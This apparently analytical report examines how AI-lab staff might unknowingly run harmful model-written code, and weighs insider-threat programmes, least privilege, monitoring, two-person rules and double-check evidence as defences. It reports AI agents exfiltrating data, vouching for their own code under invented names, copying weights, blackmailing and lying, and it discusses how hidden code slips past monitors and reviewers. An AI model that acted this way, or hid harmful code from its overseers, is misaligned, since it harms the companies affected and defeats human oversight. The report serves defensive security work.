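| Case | Who or what ran the code | Access the code gained | Data sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request in AISI's test | A student who suspected it | One container | No credentials |
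| Package files in AISI's test | GitHub's Dependabot service | At least 53 containers | No compromise found |
| Package on PyPI | 15 systems, including a malware scanner | A security company's credentials and database | Yes |
| Flaws in Claude Code and Cursor | Trusted programs on the user's computer | The user's privileges | No attack reported |
| Amazon outage | Kiro itself | An engineer's permissions | None reported |
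| Stuxnet | Computers that staff or a recruited agent had exposed to it | Industrial controllers | Sabotage was the main aim |

None of these incidents involved laboratory staff unknowingly running model-written code that then exfiltrated data. The PyPI package came closest in outcome, but a scanner, not a staff member, ran it. Anthropic's February exercise with the emailed prompt had the most similar setting, because an employee's credentials left the company, but a colleague had written the prompt as a test.

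That gap in the public record is limited evidence of safety, because the incidents that did become public suggest that companies might not notice such a case. The organisations affected by Anthropic's tests had not detected the intrusions, and Anthropic found them only because a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. Its initial search of about 141,000 test runs identified three incidents but missed a fourth, from January, in a set of transcripts that Anthropic had overlooked.

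Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further incidents as severe as the four. This is fairly reassuring about what models did during those sessions, although Claude was again judging transcripts that might contain persuasive excuses. But a transcript ends before transferred code takes effect, and the workstation's records would show only the researcher's activity unless the company had recorded where the script came from.

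An absence of public reports would be weak evidence that there had been no cases if each case was unlikely to be disclosed. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff across the industry had unknowingly run five such scripts, and that each case had a 10% chance of being both recognised and made public. There would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the public never heard of any of them. If the chance of disclosure were 90% per case, all five would stay hidden only once in 100,000 times, so an absence of reports would almost rule out five cases. The true number could easily be zero.

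The chance of discovery also depends on what the code does. AISI noticed its incident because data was leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and it stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. A script that sent a terabyte of weights to an unfamiliar address might well be noticed too, but one that sent a short password to a service the company uses every day probably would not. An absence of reports is therefore stronger evidence against large thefts than against small ones.

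## Insider-threat research on staff who do harm unknowingly

For more than a decade, security specialists have studied employees who cause harm by mistake. In most of their cases, someone lost a laptop, sent a file to the wrong address or opened a malicious email, which is not quite what the researcher with the log script does. But the researcher also has authorised access and good intentions, so this work is a reasonable place to look for safeguards, although some of the usual ones depend on the insider having a motive.

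### Definitions that include unwitting harm

Official definitions of "insider threat" include staff who do harm unknowingly, as well as spies and employees with a grudge. In 2012 the US National Insider Threat Task Force defined it as the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes this definition and stresses that it does not require malicious intent. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also uses the phrase "wittingly or unwittingly". Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) covers people who might use their access "either maliciously or unintentionally".

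The most detailed definition of the unintentional kind comes from CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon. According to the CERT Insider Threat Team's *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014), such a person meets four conditions:

1. They are a current or former employee, contractor or business partner.
2. They have, or had, authorised access to the organisation's network, systems or data.
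3. They act, or fail to act, without malicious intent.
4. They unwittingly cause harm to the organisation's resources, or substantially raise the probability of serious harm in future.

The researcher would meet all four if the log script were harmful. A script that sends a login key to an outside address would count even before anyone used the key, because no loss has to have occurred yet. A person can also knowingly break a rule and still be an unintentional insider, as in CERT's example of a guard who doesn't check badges and lets in someone who sets the building on fire.

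CISA distinguishes negligent insiders, who generally know the security policy and ignore it, from accidental ones, who make a mistake such as opening an attachment that contains a virus. A researcher who runs a model-written script without reading it is negligent if the employer requires staff to read such scripts first. Without that rule, the same act is an accident, and disciplining the researcher would not fix much.

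The UK's protective security agency, NPSA, says an "insider event" may be intentional or unintentional, but reserves "insider threat" for people who intend to cause harm or are likely to. Under these definitions, a careful researcher could take part in an insider event without being an insider threat.

### What CERT's case files contain

In *Unintentional Insider Threat*, a 2014 conference paper, Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues reported CERT's first results. They gathered incidents from public sources and CERT's own database, and found 35 with enough information to analyse.

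| Category | Typical incident | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental disclosure | Someone posts sensitive information online or sends it to the wrong person | 49% |
| Portable equipment | Someone loses a laptop, phone or memory stick, or a thief takes it | 28% |
| Malicious code | An outsider tricks someone into letting in harmful software | 17% |
| Paper records | Someone loses or discards documents | 6% |

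The malicious-code category is the closest match to researchers running model-written code, but it contained only about six cases. CERT's later collection had 110 cases of all kinds. In 44 of them, an outsider used phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files) or a similar deception, and 23 of those 44 involved malicious software.

In 19 of the 23 malware cases, the attack continued in further stages after the first employee's mistake. In one, an employee of a government organisation opened an email that let attackers steal a username and password. Several weeks later, the attackers used these to get into the employee's computer, moved on to other systems and took about 8.2 gigabytes of data. The systems they reached held the Social Security numbers of millions of people. The organisation had neither encrypted the data nor required a second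 proof of identity at login, which made the stolen password more useful to the attackers. A harmful log script could start a similar attack by copying a credential that somebody later uses from elsewhere.

The two cases are less alike in how people come to run the code. A phishing message usually arrives unasked, and most recipients ignore it. Greitzer and colleagues cite studies in which 3% to 11% of people responded. The researcher asked for the log script and intends to run it, so those percentages would badly underestimate how often transferred code gets executed.

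The CERT Insider Threat Team acknowledged that organisations are reluctant to report such incidents, and that it often had to rely on news stories and court transcripts that did not explain why the employee had made the mistake. Commercial and government organisations had more cases of one type, but this may be because they had stricter reporting requirements. The team wrote that case studies cannot support general conclusions, though they can suggest what to test. The percentages in the table therefore describe only the incidents that became public. They leave out incidents that nobody noticed, and a script that quietly copies a key is much easier to miss than a lost laptop.

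### Workload, time pressure and how people judge risk

Since the case files seldom explained the mistakes, Greitzer and colleagues reviewed other research on human error. Time pressure makes even well-trained people perform worse. Stress narrows attention, so people notice fewer warning signs. People with a lot of email are more likely to answer a phishing message. Under a heavy mental workload, people tend to lower their standards and skip some security steps, including critical ones.

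This last finding fits an AI company fairly well. A busy researcher can skip reading a two-hundred-line script without any immediate consequence, because the chart appears either way. If the model produces scripts faster than before, the researcher also has more to read.

Research in the review also suggests that when people judge risk, the size of a possible loss may influence them more than its probability, and that they give too much weight to spectacular incidents. A researcher could take the idea of a model breaking out of its sandbox very seriously and still run a plotting script without considering the risk. Some computer users also see extra security features as an unnecessary delay.

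Most of these studies concerned phishing or general work performance, not code, and the CERT team calls the factors "potential" because its own research had not shown that they cause incidents. Greitzer and colleagues still give sensible practical advice. They recommend relieving workload and making security tools easier to use, and they conclude that training has limits and that organisations also need automatic safeguards that work when people make mistakes.

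### Three roles that are easy to confuse

In discussions of AI, "insider threat" can mean a malicious employee, an AI system with its own access, or an employee who runs an AI system's code without knowing it is harmful. All three could cause the same harm, such as the theft of model weights, but the evidence and the useful responses differ.

| | Malicious employee | AI system treated as an insider | Employee who unknowingly runs a model's code |
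|---|---|---|---|
| Who might intend harm | The employee | The model | The model, an outsider who manipulated it, or nobody |
| Whose access does the damage | The employee's | The model's | The employee's |
| Where signs of intent might appear | The employee's conduct and messages | The model's reasoning, actions and test results | The model's session, before the code ran |
| What the logs show during the harm | An authorised employee | An agent's session | An authorised employee |

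The researcher looks like a malicious employee in the logs. An investigator who found that the researcher's account had sent out a credential might reasonably suspect the researcher first, and could spend days searching messages and finances that contain nothing relevant. A real thief could also blame a model for a script that the thief wrote.

If the company treated the case as one of an AI insider, it would probably make a different mistake and restrict the model, which was already in a sandbox, when it needs to restrict the researcher's access.

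Official guidance mostly addresses the other two roles. CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026, its first revision since 2020. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* and SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) report that the guide's new AI material covers AI used to manipulate or deceive people. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) describes broader coverage, including employees who poison training data, alter a model's parameters or leak information through unapproved AI tools. A model that hid something in a script would be deceiving an employee, but the examples in these accounts are phishing messages and deepfakes, not code from a tool the employer supplied.

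Guidance on harm caused by AI systems followed in October. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that CISA and the National Security Agency led work on voluntary advice that AI developers strengthen the sandboxes in which they test models. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that another document lists ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents.

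### Apollo Research's argument that AI is an insider risk

Pistillo and colleagues make the fullest case for treating an AI system as an insider. Three of the four work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Their memorandum is about models that government agencies and contractors use for sensitive work.

The memorandum reduces insider risk to two elements: authorised access, and actions that can damage national security, whether or not anyone intends the damage. AI models increasingly have such access. The US Department of War has put them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. In experiments, models have leaked information, blackmailed people, sabotaged tasks, tried to copy their own weights and lied about what they had done. They also make ordinary mistakes that could expose secrets. The memorandum concludes that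 the risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people.

The memorandum then notes that most insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so the programmes that watch for dangerous employees may not cover models. It recommends three measures for models with sensitive access: adversarial tests in the setting where the model will work, continuous monitoring that can block harmful actions, and controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past the tests and monitoring. It also acknowledges that a model that behaves badly in an artificial experiment may not do so in use.

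The argument is convincing about consequences, because a leaked document does the same damage whoever leaked it, and a security programme that ignores one kind of leaker has an obvious gap. It is less convincing if "indistinguishable" means that the risks are also alike in other respects, because models differ from employees in several ways that affect the choice of safeguards.

Copies of a model can all share a fault. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 1,000 employees has an independent 0.1% chance of being malicious. The company should expect about one malicious employee, and the chance of more than five is below 0.1%. Now suppose the company runs 1,000 copies of one model, with a 0.1% chance that they all share a harmful aim. The expected number of malicious copies is again one, but the actual number would be either zero or 1,000. Safeguards that assume most colleagues are honest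 would fail if all 1,000 were malicious. The difference is smaller in practice because copies of a model do not always act alike, as the differing runs of Mythos 5 in AISI's tests showed.

Security Today reports that CISA's revised guide cites research putting the average time to contain an insider incident at 81 days. An insider programme can help on that timescale because colleagues may notice changes in someone's behaviour over weeks. But a script can send a credential in under a second, so a weekly meeting about worrying behaviour would come too late.

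Models also have no debts, grievances or foreign relatives for an investigator to examine, so the memorandum proposes adversarial testing where a human programme would use background checks. This can partly make up for the difference, because companies can test a model far more thoroughly than any employee by running the same scenario thousands of times with small changes. However, a model may recognise the test.

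Transfers don't fit the memorandum's two elements well. In the log example, the researcher has extensive access but no harmful aim, and the model, which might have one, has almost no access. An insider programme that examined each of them separately could clear both, so it would have to consider the script, which runs the model's instructions with the researcher's privileges.

### Which safeguards work without a motive

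Delaney and colleagues list the measures they think AI companies should report to regulators, including background checks, access limits, monitoring, data-loss prevention and training. This part of their guide deals with employees who deliberately abuse their access, so each measure needs to be reassessed for employees who mean well and have permission to do what they are doing.

Vetting does very little to prevent unknowing harm, because the researcher has no motive for a background check to find. It remains useful against malicious employees, and a record of past security violations might identify people who habitually skip steps. Delaney and colleagues also want companies to report such violations, whatever the intent. Even a company with perfectly loyal staff would be exposed to harmful scripts.

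Least privilege, the principle that each person or program should have only the access it needs for its task, works almost as well against unknowing harm as it does against a thief. If the researcher's workstation held a credential that could only read the training logs, the log script could not use it to reach model weights or source code, regardless of who wrote the script or why. In SecureWorld, Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust also recommends "just-in-time" access, which is granted when a person needs it and removed soon afterwards. A credential that expired after an hour would be less useful to someone who stole it, but a script that acts immediately would still have plenty of time. The main drawback is inconvenience. Researchers often don't know in advance which data they will need, and repeated requests for access could push them towards the workarounds that writers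 on AI containment warned about.

Activity monitoring is less effective against unknowing harm because it often searches for signs of dishonesty. One search rule in Carnegie Mellon University's slides looks for large emails that people with disabled accounts sent to outside addresses in the previous 30 days. This is a sensible way to catch someone taking files to a new job, but it would miss a researcher who runs model-written code outside the sandbox and has no plans to leave. Rex Booth of the identity-security company SailPoint told SecureWorld that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell whether the cause is malice, a simple mistake or a compromised account.

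Monitoring can work better if it covers programs as well as people. A researcher may have good reason to use a login key several times a day, but a script that draws charts doesn't need to open one. A rule based on what that kind of program should do could raise an alarm without assuming anything about the researcher's motives. Someone would first have to enter the script's purpose into the monitoring system, which is easy for a nightly job but tedious for code that is run once.

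Data-loss prevention, which scans outgoing data for sensitive material, also works the same way whatever the user's motive. It should catch a script that sends out a recognisable file of customer records or a very large amount of data. It is less reliable at catching a short password, especially if the script encrypts it first. Carl Windsor of the security company Fortinet says in SecureWorld that most insider data loss is routine negligence, such as a file sent to the wrong address or uploaded to a personal account. Data-loss tools suit those cases because nobody is trying to hide anything, whereas a harmful script may hide what it does even though the user running it is honest.

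Training helps to some extent, but standard courses don't prepare staff for this case. They teach staff to distrust unexpected messages from strangers, whereas the log script is an expected reply from a tool the employer provides. A course could instead teach people to check which files a script opens and which addresses it contacts. This might help, since code reviewers in Braz and colleagues' second experiment noticed far more security problems when simply told to look for them, though many still missed a flaw. Mika Aalto, who runs the training company Hoxhunt, argues for replacing annual courses with advice at the moment of a risky action, which is the sort of training Hoxhunt sells. A reminder could appear when someone downloads a script, though approval fatigue could make people ignore it.

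Reporting without blame may be more valuable against unknowing harm than against theft, because thieves do not report themselves. A researcher who sees that a script tried to open a key file is more likely to report it if they won't be punished. The CERT Insider Threat Team recommended studying whether organisations could report incidents anonymously and without penalties. It also adapted a system from industrial safety for recording near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

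Its example is an employee who meant to email her company's quarterly forecast to her boss but sent it to a journalist at a trade magazine, because her email program had filled in the wrong address. She discovered the mistake when the journalist replied, and reported it at once. The company demanded that the magazine destroy the data. In CERT's system, the company would then look for the cause, fix it and tell other people who could make the same mistake. For a suspicious script, this might mean finding everyone else who had received similar code from the same model. Blame-free reporting cannot help if the researcher never notices the harm.

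### How many alarms would be real

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful scripts are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff at a large company make 10,000 transfers a day and that one harmful script appears every ten days. The monitor detects 90% of harmful scripts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Over 100 days | Harmful scripts | Harmless scripts | Total |
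|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9 | About 10,000 | About 10,009 |
| No alarm | 1 | About 989,990 | About 989,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

The company would get about 100 false alarms a day and one true alarm every 11 days, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. Aalto's description of insider threats as "needles in boxes of needles" fits because nearly everyone the monitor flags is an authorised person doing their job.

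The labour is affordable, since 100 alarms a day at ten minutes each take about 17 hours, or the time of just over two full-time investigators. Keeping those investigators attentive is harder, because someone who handles 50 alarms a day would wait about 22 working days, on average, for a real one. If investigators then recognised only half of the real ones, the company would stop about 45% of harmful scripts instead of 90%. The example would also produce about 700 alarms a week, many times the number of flagged transcripts that Anthropic's researchers were reading in April.

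Improving the detection rate would barely change the proportion of alarms that are real. Even if a monitor caught every harmful script, only about one in 1,000 of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help much more, raising the proportion to about one in 110.

Least privilege could also help by reducing the number of transfers that need strict checking. If only 500 of the 10,000 scripts transferred each day ran with access to anything sensitive, and all the harmful scripts were among them, the same monitor would raise five false alarms a day and about one alarm in 57 would be real. The company could check the rest less strictly because they could do little damage.

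A company could also have the monitor automatically block flagged scripts and let researchers ask for a review. False alarms would stop one harmless script in a hundred, which many researchers would probably tolerate. If the monitor checks scripts before they run, blocking can also stop a script that would finish in a second, too fast for anyone to investigate. But a researcher who asks for a review believes the script is harmless, so a reviewer who simply accepts the researcher's word would let a harmful script through.

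### RAND's advice on protecting weights from insiders

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, gives the most detailed recommendations for protecting model weights. It advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with strict access controls, and to authorise fewer people to access them. It also recommends insider-threat programmes, and interfaces that let staff use a model while making its weights hard to extract. It calls for several layers of defence in case one fails, including confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data during processing.

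Most of this advice works even when the insider has no harmful motive. Insider programmes may concentrate on suspicious people, but cutting the number of authorised accounts also cuts the number of workstations on which a harmful script could reach the weights. Hardened interfaces may matter even more for researchers, many of whom need to run a model and measure its behaviour but never need its weights file. If the researcher's credentials gave access only to such an interface, the log script could query the model but not copy it directly.

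Delaney and colleagues suggest figures that would show whether a company has done this. They ask for approximate counts of the employees and contractors who can use a model, retrain it or read its weights, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. They also ask about multi-person approval for sensitive operations. A low count for weights would be reassuring about theft of the model, but a script could still take source code, training logs or login keys from a much larger number of machines.

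## Two-person rules and when a second check helps

Approval by more than one person is an old safeguard, and Delaney and colleagues ask AI companies to report on it. Its strictest form, the two-person rule, comes from nuclear weapons and requires two authorised people to take part before a sensitive action can happen. Under this rule, a colleague would have to agree before the researcher could run the log script. How much this would help depends on how often the colleague would notice something the researcher missed.

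### What the rule requires

The US Air Force wants to prevent anyone working alone from making a mistake with a nuclear weapon or doing something forbidden to it, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. American safety rules therefore require at least two authorised people to be present during almost any operation with a weapon. Both must know the task well enough to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step.

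The equipment also prevents either person from completing the task alone. In a Minuteman missile's control centre, a safe with two locks holds the codes that authenticate a launch order, and each officer can open only one lock. They then have to turn two keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013) bars people from two-person teams if they have access to a category of secrets that includes ways of bypassing a weapon's safeguards. The directive gives no reason, but someone with that knowledge could presumably do more harm than an ordinary technician if their partner was briefly inattentive.

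Armed forces handle their most sensitive encryption keys in a similar way. Two people hold different combinations to the safe, so neither can copy a key without the other. Organisations can also split a digital key into shares, so no single person holds all of it.

### System administrators and model weights

In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computer systems for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists secret documents about its surveillance programmes. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that about 1,000 system administrators had similar access in parts of its network, and The Washington Times (2013) reported that most of them were contractors. Dark Reading's *NSA Tests IT Access Control Restrictions* describes a proposal to require two people for any access to highly sensitive data, even for maintenance. The two would have comparable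 authority and experience, which is sensible because a junior employee may hesitate to challenge a senior one.

Alexander later said the agency had adopted the rule. Schneier, in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, quotes a report that an administrator like Snowden could now access or move key information only with another administrator present. The agency also locked its server rooms and required two people to enter them together. With some 15,000 sites to fix, Alexander expected the change to take time. Schneier compares it to the case of John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who sold encryption secrets to the Soviet Union.

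AI developers have adopted two-person rules for model weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, which describes stricter safeguards the company introduced in May 2025, lists two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. Another control is binary allowlisting, which lets a computer run only approved programs. This would stop an unfamiliar program file but may not stop the log script, because the script runs through Python, which a research workstation would almost certainly have to allow.

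Two-party authorisation makes it harder for one employee to steal the weights, but it protects less against a script that runs after the second person has approved access. If the approval covers an afternoon's work with the weights, any program the researcher starts that afternoon may be able to use that access, including one that neither person has read.

A passage of Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in the blog post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, also excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the threats its safeguards had to stop. It defined them as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access, so a researcher who regularly works with weights counts as one, even with no bad intent. The exclusion is understandable because a determined thief with legitimate access is very hard to stop, but it also covers the employees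 whose workstations would be most useful to a harmful script.

### Two loyal people can miss the same thing

A two-person rule is extremely effective against a lone traitor. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is disloyal. If a theft requires two people and the company pairs employees at random, both will be disloyal in only about one pair in a million. A thief could still try to recruit or mislead a partner, but that is risky.

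This calculation is irrelevant to a transfer, because both people may be loyal. The researcher and the colleague want an accurate chart, and neither would knowingly send a credential to an outside address. The rule then protects the company only if one of them notices the line of code that would send it.

The nuclear two-person rule was meant to catch honest mistakes too, which is why both people must understand the task. But nuclear crews work from certified procedures, so a partner can compare each action with the written step. The log script's two hundred lines have no such reference, so the colleague has to work out what the code does and then decide whether a plotting script should do it.

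### The chance that both miss a fault

Suppose two reviewers each miss a fault with probability m. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability m². With m = 0.3, that is 9%, compared with 30% for one reviewer.

Real reviewers often miss the same things. To allow for this, count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0 for each reviewer. Each count has mean m and variance m(1 − m). The covariance of the two counts is the probability that both miss, minus m². Their correlation r is this covariance divided by m(1 − m), so rearranging gives:

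P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1 − m)

Dividing by m and subtracting the result from 1 gives (1 − m)(1 − r), the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second reviewer catches.

| Correlation between misses (m = 0.3) | Both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

If the correlation between two reviewers' misses is 0.5, the second reviewer catches half as many additional problems as an independent one would. The correlation can be slightly negative, for instance if one person focuses on which files the script opens and the other on where it sends data.

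Reviewers' misses will be somewhat correlated even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose half of all faults are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, but two reviewers working separately would both miss about 15%, a correlation of 0.3. Someone hiding harmful code would choose the hard kind, and both reviewers would miss about 30% of those.

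Reducing a reviewer's chance of missing a problem (m) can matter more than adding a second reviewer. Telling Braz and colleagues' reviewers to look for security problems cut the share who missed the logged password from 97% to 54%. Two independent reviewers without that instruction would both miss it 94% of the time. One instructed reviewer would therefore catch it far more often than two uninstructed ones, with half the labour.

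### What makes reviewers miss the same faults

In hospitals, two nurses often check a medicine before a patient receives it. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, distinguishes two sources of error. One is a random slip by one person, such as a miscalculated dose, which a second person who repeats the calculation will rarely make too. The other is something like a confusing label, which may mislead both people even if they check separately. According to ISMP's *Independent Double Checks*, double checks are often less successful against the second type.

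If a model's explanation of its script is misleading and the researcher passes it on, the researcher and the checker start from the same wrong idea, as they might with a confusing label. ISMP gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The nurse has told the checker what to find, which is called priming.

ISMP's review of failed checks also found that some checkers deferred to authority or placed too much trust in the person whose work they were checking. Some stopped looking once the first details seemed right, and others assumed that somebody else would catch any mistake. All of these could easily happen when a senior researcher asks a new colleague to approve a script before a deadline. Haste affects both people at once, so it can raise both the miss rate and the correlation between their errors.

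A second model may also share the first model's blind spots, particularly if the same company trained both. Other companies' models found bugs in paddo's code after Claude had reviewed it, which is consistent with this concern but does not measure how much the models' blind spots overlap. A different developer's model may therefore be a better second reviewer, though models trained on much the same public code could still share weaknesses. A second account also does not prove that there is a second reviewer. In AISI's test, the agent vouched for its own pull request under another invented name.

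### What double-checking does for medicines

The largest body of evidence comes from hospitals. At a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016, observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 patients, and recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how the doses had been checked compared what each patient received with the medical record to find errors.

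Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Two nurses checked nearly all of them, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent. In 3,296 cases (92.5%), one nurse primed the other. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one, and the difference was still not significant after the researchers adjusted for the patient, the nurse and the circumstances. These rates are high partly because the study counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for timing.

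For the other 1,577 doses, the second check was optional, and nurses chose to do one about a quarter of the time. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses that got a second check. One possible reason is that nurses asked for help when unsure and paid attention to the answer. But the checks were not randomly assigned, so the checked doses may have differed in other ways.

The study is strong evidence that a written rule can produce near-perfect compliance with very little benefit. It included too few independent checks to show whether they work. The review article *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* likewise warns that a record of a completed check does not show that the check was independent or attentive. The same is true of an approval recorded beside a script.

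Randomised trials are more favourable to double-checking. In one trial on real wards, it reduced errors from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 medicines. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checks in a simulated emergency with planted errors. Double-checking raised detection of a wrong dose from 9% to 33%, and of a wrong vial from 54% to 100%.

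If two independent checkers each found 9% of the dosing errors, together they would find about 17%. The real pairs did better, so working together may sometimes help people notice more. But the double-check group had only 21 pairs, so the difference could be chance, and two-thirds of the pairs still missed the wrong dose. Some second nurses wrongly reassured a partner who had voiced a concern.

A check can also fail because it covers the wrong step. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* identified 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without noticing the error, which suggests that in the other 15 the check did not cover that step.

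*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a review of 13 studies, found insufficient evidence that two checks reduce errors or harm more than one. Only one of its three good-quality studies showed a significant reduction in errors. ISMP is more optimistic and cites pharmacy studies in which a second check caught 95% of errors. Much of the disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. A pharmacist who compares a finished prescription with the original order has a clear standard and can work alone, while nurses at a bedside often check together amid interruptions.

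ISMP cites an experiment in which an explicit prompt to verify the patient's identity raised detection of wrong-patient errors from 15% to 80%. Checklists may have helped nurses more than code reviewers because matching a name is mechanical, whereas deciding whether a line of code is safe requires judgement. A second reviewer would therefore probably benefit most from specific questions with checkable answers, such as which addresses the script contacts.

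### When two people agree on the wrong thing

Economists have tested a related idea, the "four-eyes principle", as a remedy for corruption. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011), 192 people played a bribery game for money over ten rounds. A client could offer an official a bribe, and the official could reject it, keep it and do nothing, or return the favour. A completed deal paid both players but cost the public more than their combined gain.

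In some sessions, two officials decided jointly and each had a veto. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they chose again, and then had a minute to exchange messages. If they still disagreed, the honest option took effect. Corruption rose sharply with a second official. Single officials completed 25% of possible deals, compared with 47% for pairs in which each person received the full bribe and 42% for pairs who split it. If the officials had decided independently, a second veto could only have reduced corruption. Schikora concluded that pairs were better at working out how to make money over several rounds.

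Other results are mixed. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, required two people on the client's side to agree. This made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. Horten, in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four Eyes Principle*, counts two experiments in which the principle increased corruption and one in which it reduced corruption.

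Laboratory games with small payments are a poor guide to serious misconduct, and nobody is bribing the researcher's colleague. But people who check each other's code may both want to finish quickly. If both need the chart for the same meeting, talking it over may help them find reasons to approve the script. A reviewer from a team with a different deadline would have less incentive to look for such reasons.

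### Why extra guards can reduce security

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards to nuclear sites could make them less secure. One reason, which *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) also explains, is that a single cause can defeat several safeguards at once. Extra guards may also make less effort because they rely on each other, which Sagan called social shirking. A third reason is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel better protected.

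People added to guard against theft can also steal. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. For model-written code, the closest equivalent is a second reviewer who runs the script to check it. If that reviewer's machine also holds credentials, the review exposes a second set.

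Shirking can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose one person working alone misses 30% of faults, but each of two reviewers misses 45% when someone else will also check. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, about 33% of faults would get past both, so the pair would do slightly worse than one person working alone.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had public data on how strong these effects are. In Sagan's illustrative model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. But if the guards otherwise act independently, two are 84% effective together and three are about 83% effective. Even under this pessimistic assumption, a second person helps, though a third does not. Under Bunn's milder assumptions, adding guards keeps helping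 well beyond the second.

Bunn also pointed out that a larger force makes a two-person rule possible, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards follow a three-person rule. Bunn recommended measuring the effects in mock attacks. An AI company could likewise plant lines in model-written code and compare what one reviewer catches with what two catch.

### Which transfers merit a second person

The need for a second person to check the code depends on what it can reach, how lasting the harm could be and how often it will run. The code's privileges are a better test than how suspicious it looks, because a model can make a harmful script look ordinary but cannot easily change which credentials a workstation holds.

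| Where the code will run, or what it will change | Second person? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A second sandbox with a copy of the logs, no network and no credentials | No | The script can neither send data out nor damage the originals |
| A workstation whose credentials can only read the logs | Usually not | The possible loss is limited, and the researcher can read the script alone |
| A machine that can reach weights, source code or other people's credentials | Yes | A single run could do lasting harm |
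| A shared tool or nightly job | Yes, before the first run and after each change | The code runs repeatedly, often with other people's access |
| The company's sandboxes, egress controls or monitors | Yes, and preferably two people besides the requester | A fault could weaken protection for every later transfer |

The researcher did not write the log script, so a company could reasonably count the researcher as one of the two people. The Claude Code team is more permissive for most changes and aims to involve at most one human, who can be the author. But the researcher wants the script to work and has already seen the model's explanation and a convincing chart. Someone who has not read the code should not count. For a sensitive run, it makes sense to count a researcher who has read the script as one person, responsible for confirming its purpose, and to require a second person who had no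 part in requesting the script.

The second person needs the exact version of the code that will run, a list of the access it will have, and one sentence from the researcher about its purpose. They should read the code before seeing the model's explanation or the researcher's opinion, and list the files it opens and the addresses it contacts before comparing their list with the researcher's. Similarly, in ISMP's example of a chemotherapy check, the nurse recalculates the dose before comparing it with the pharmacist's result. If the two lists differ, the researcher should hold off on running the script.

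The rule also needs a way to enforce it, like the missile crew's two keys. If the researcher can run the script without approval, the rule is only advice. A company can't easily stop someone from pasting thirty lines into a notebook, but a storage system can withhold a credential until two people have approved a particular script for a limited time. Amazon took a step in this direction after its Kiro outage by requiring peer review for access to production systems. With a check on the credential, the company also doesn't need to identify every piece of model-written code, because the check applies to any code that tries to use the credential.

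### The case against checking every script

A second check takes time even when it achieves little. In the Sydney hospital, the checking nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each dose. Across the hospital, required checks took about 133 nurse-hours a day, costing roughly A$2.7 million a year. Those totals exclude the time nurses spent looking for someone to do the check.

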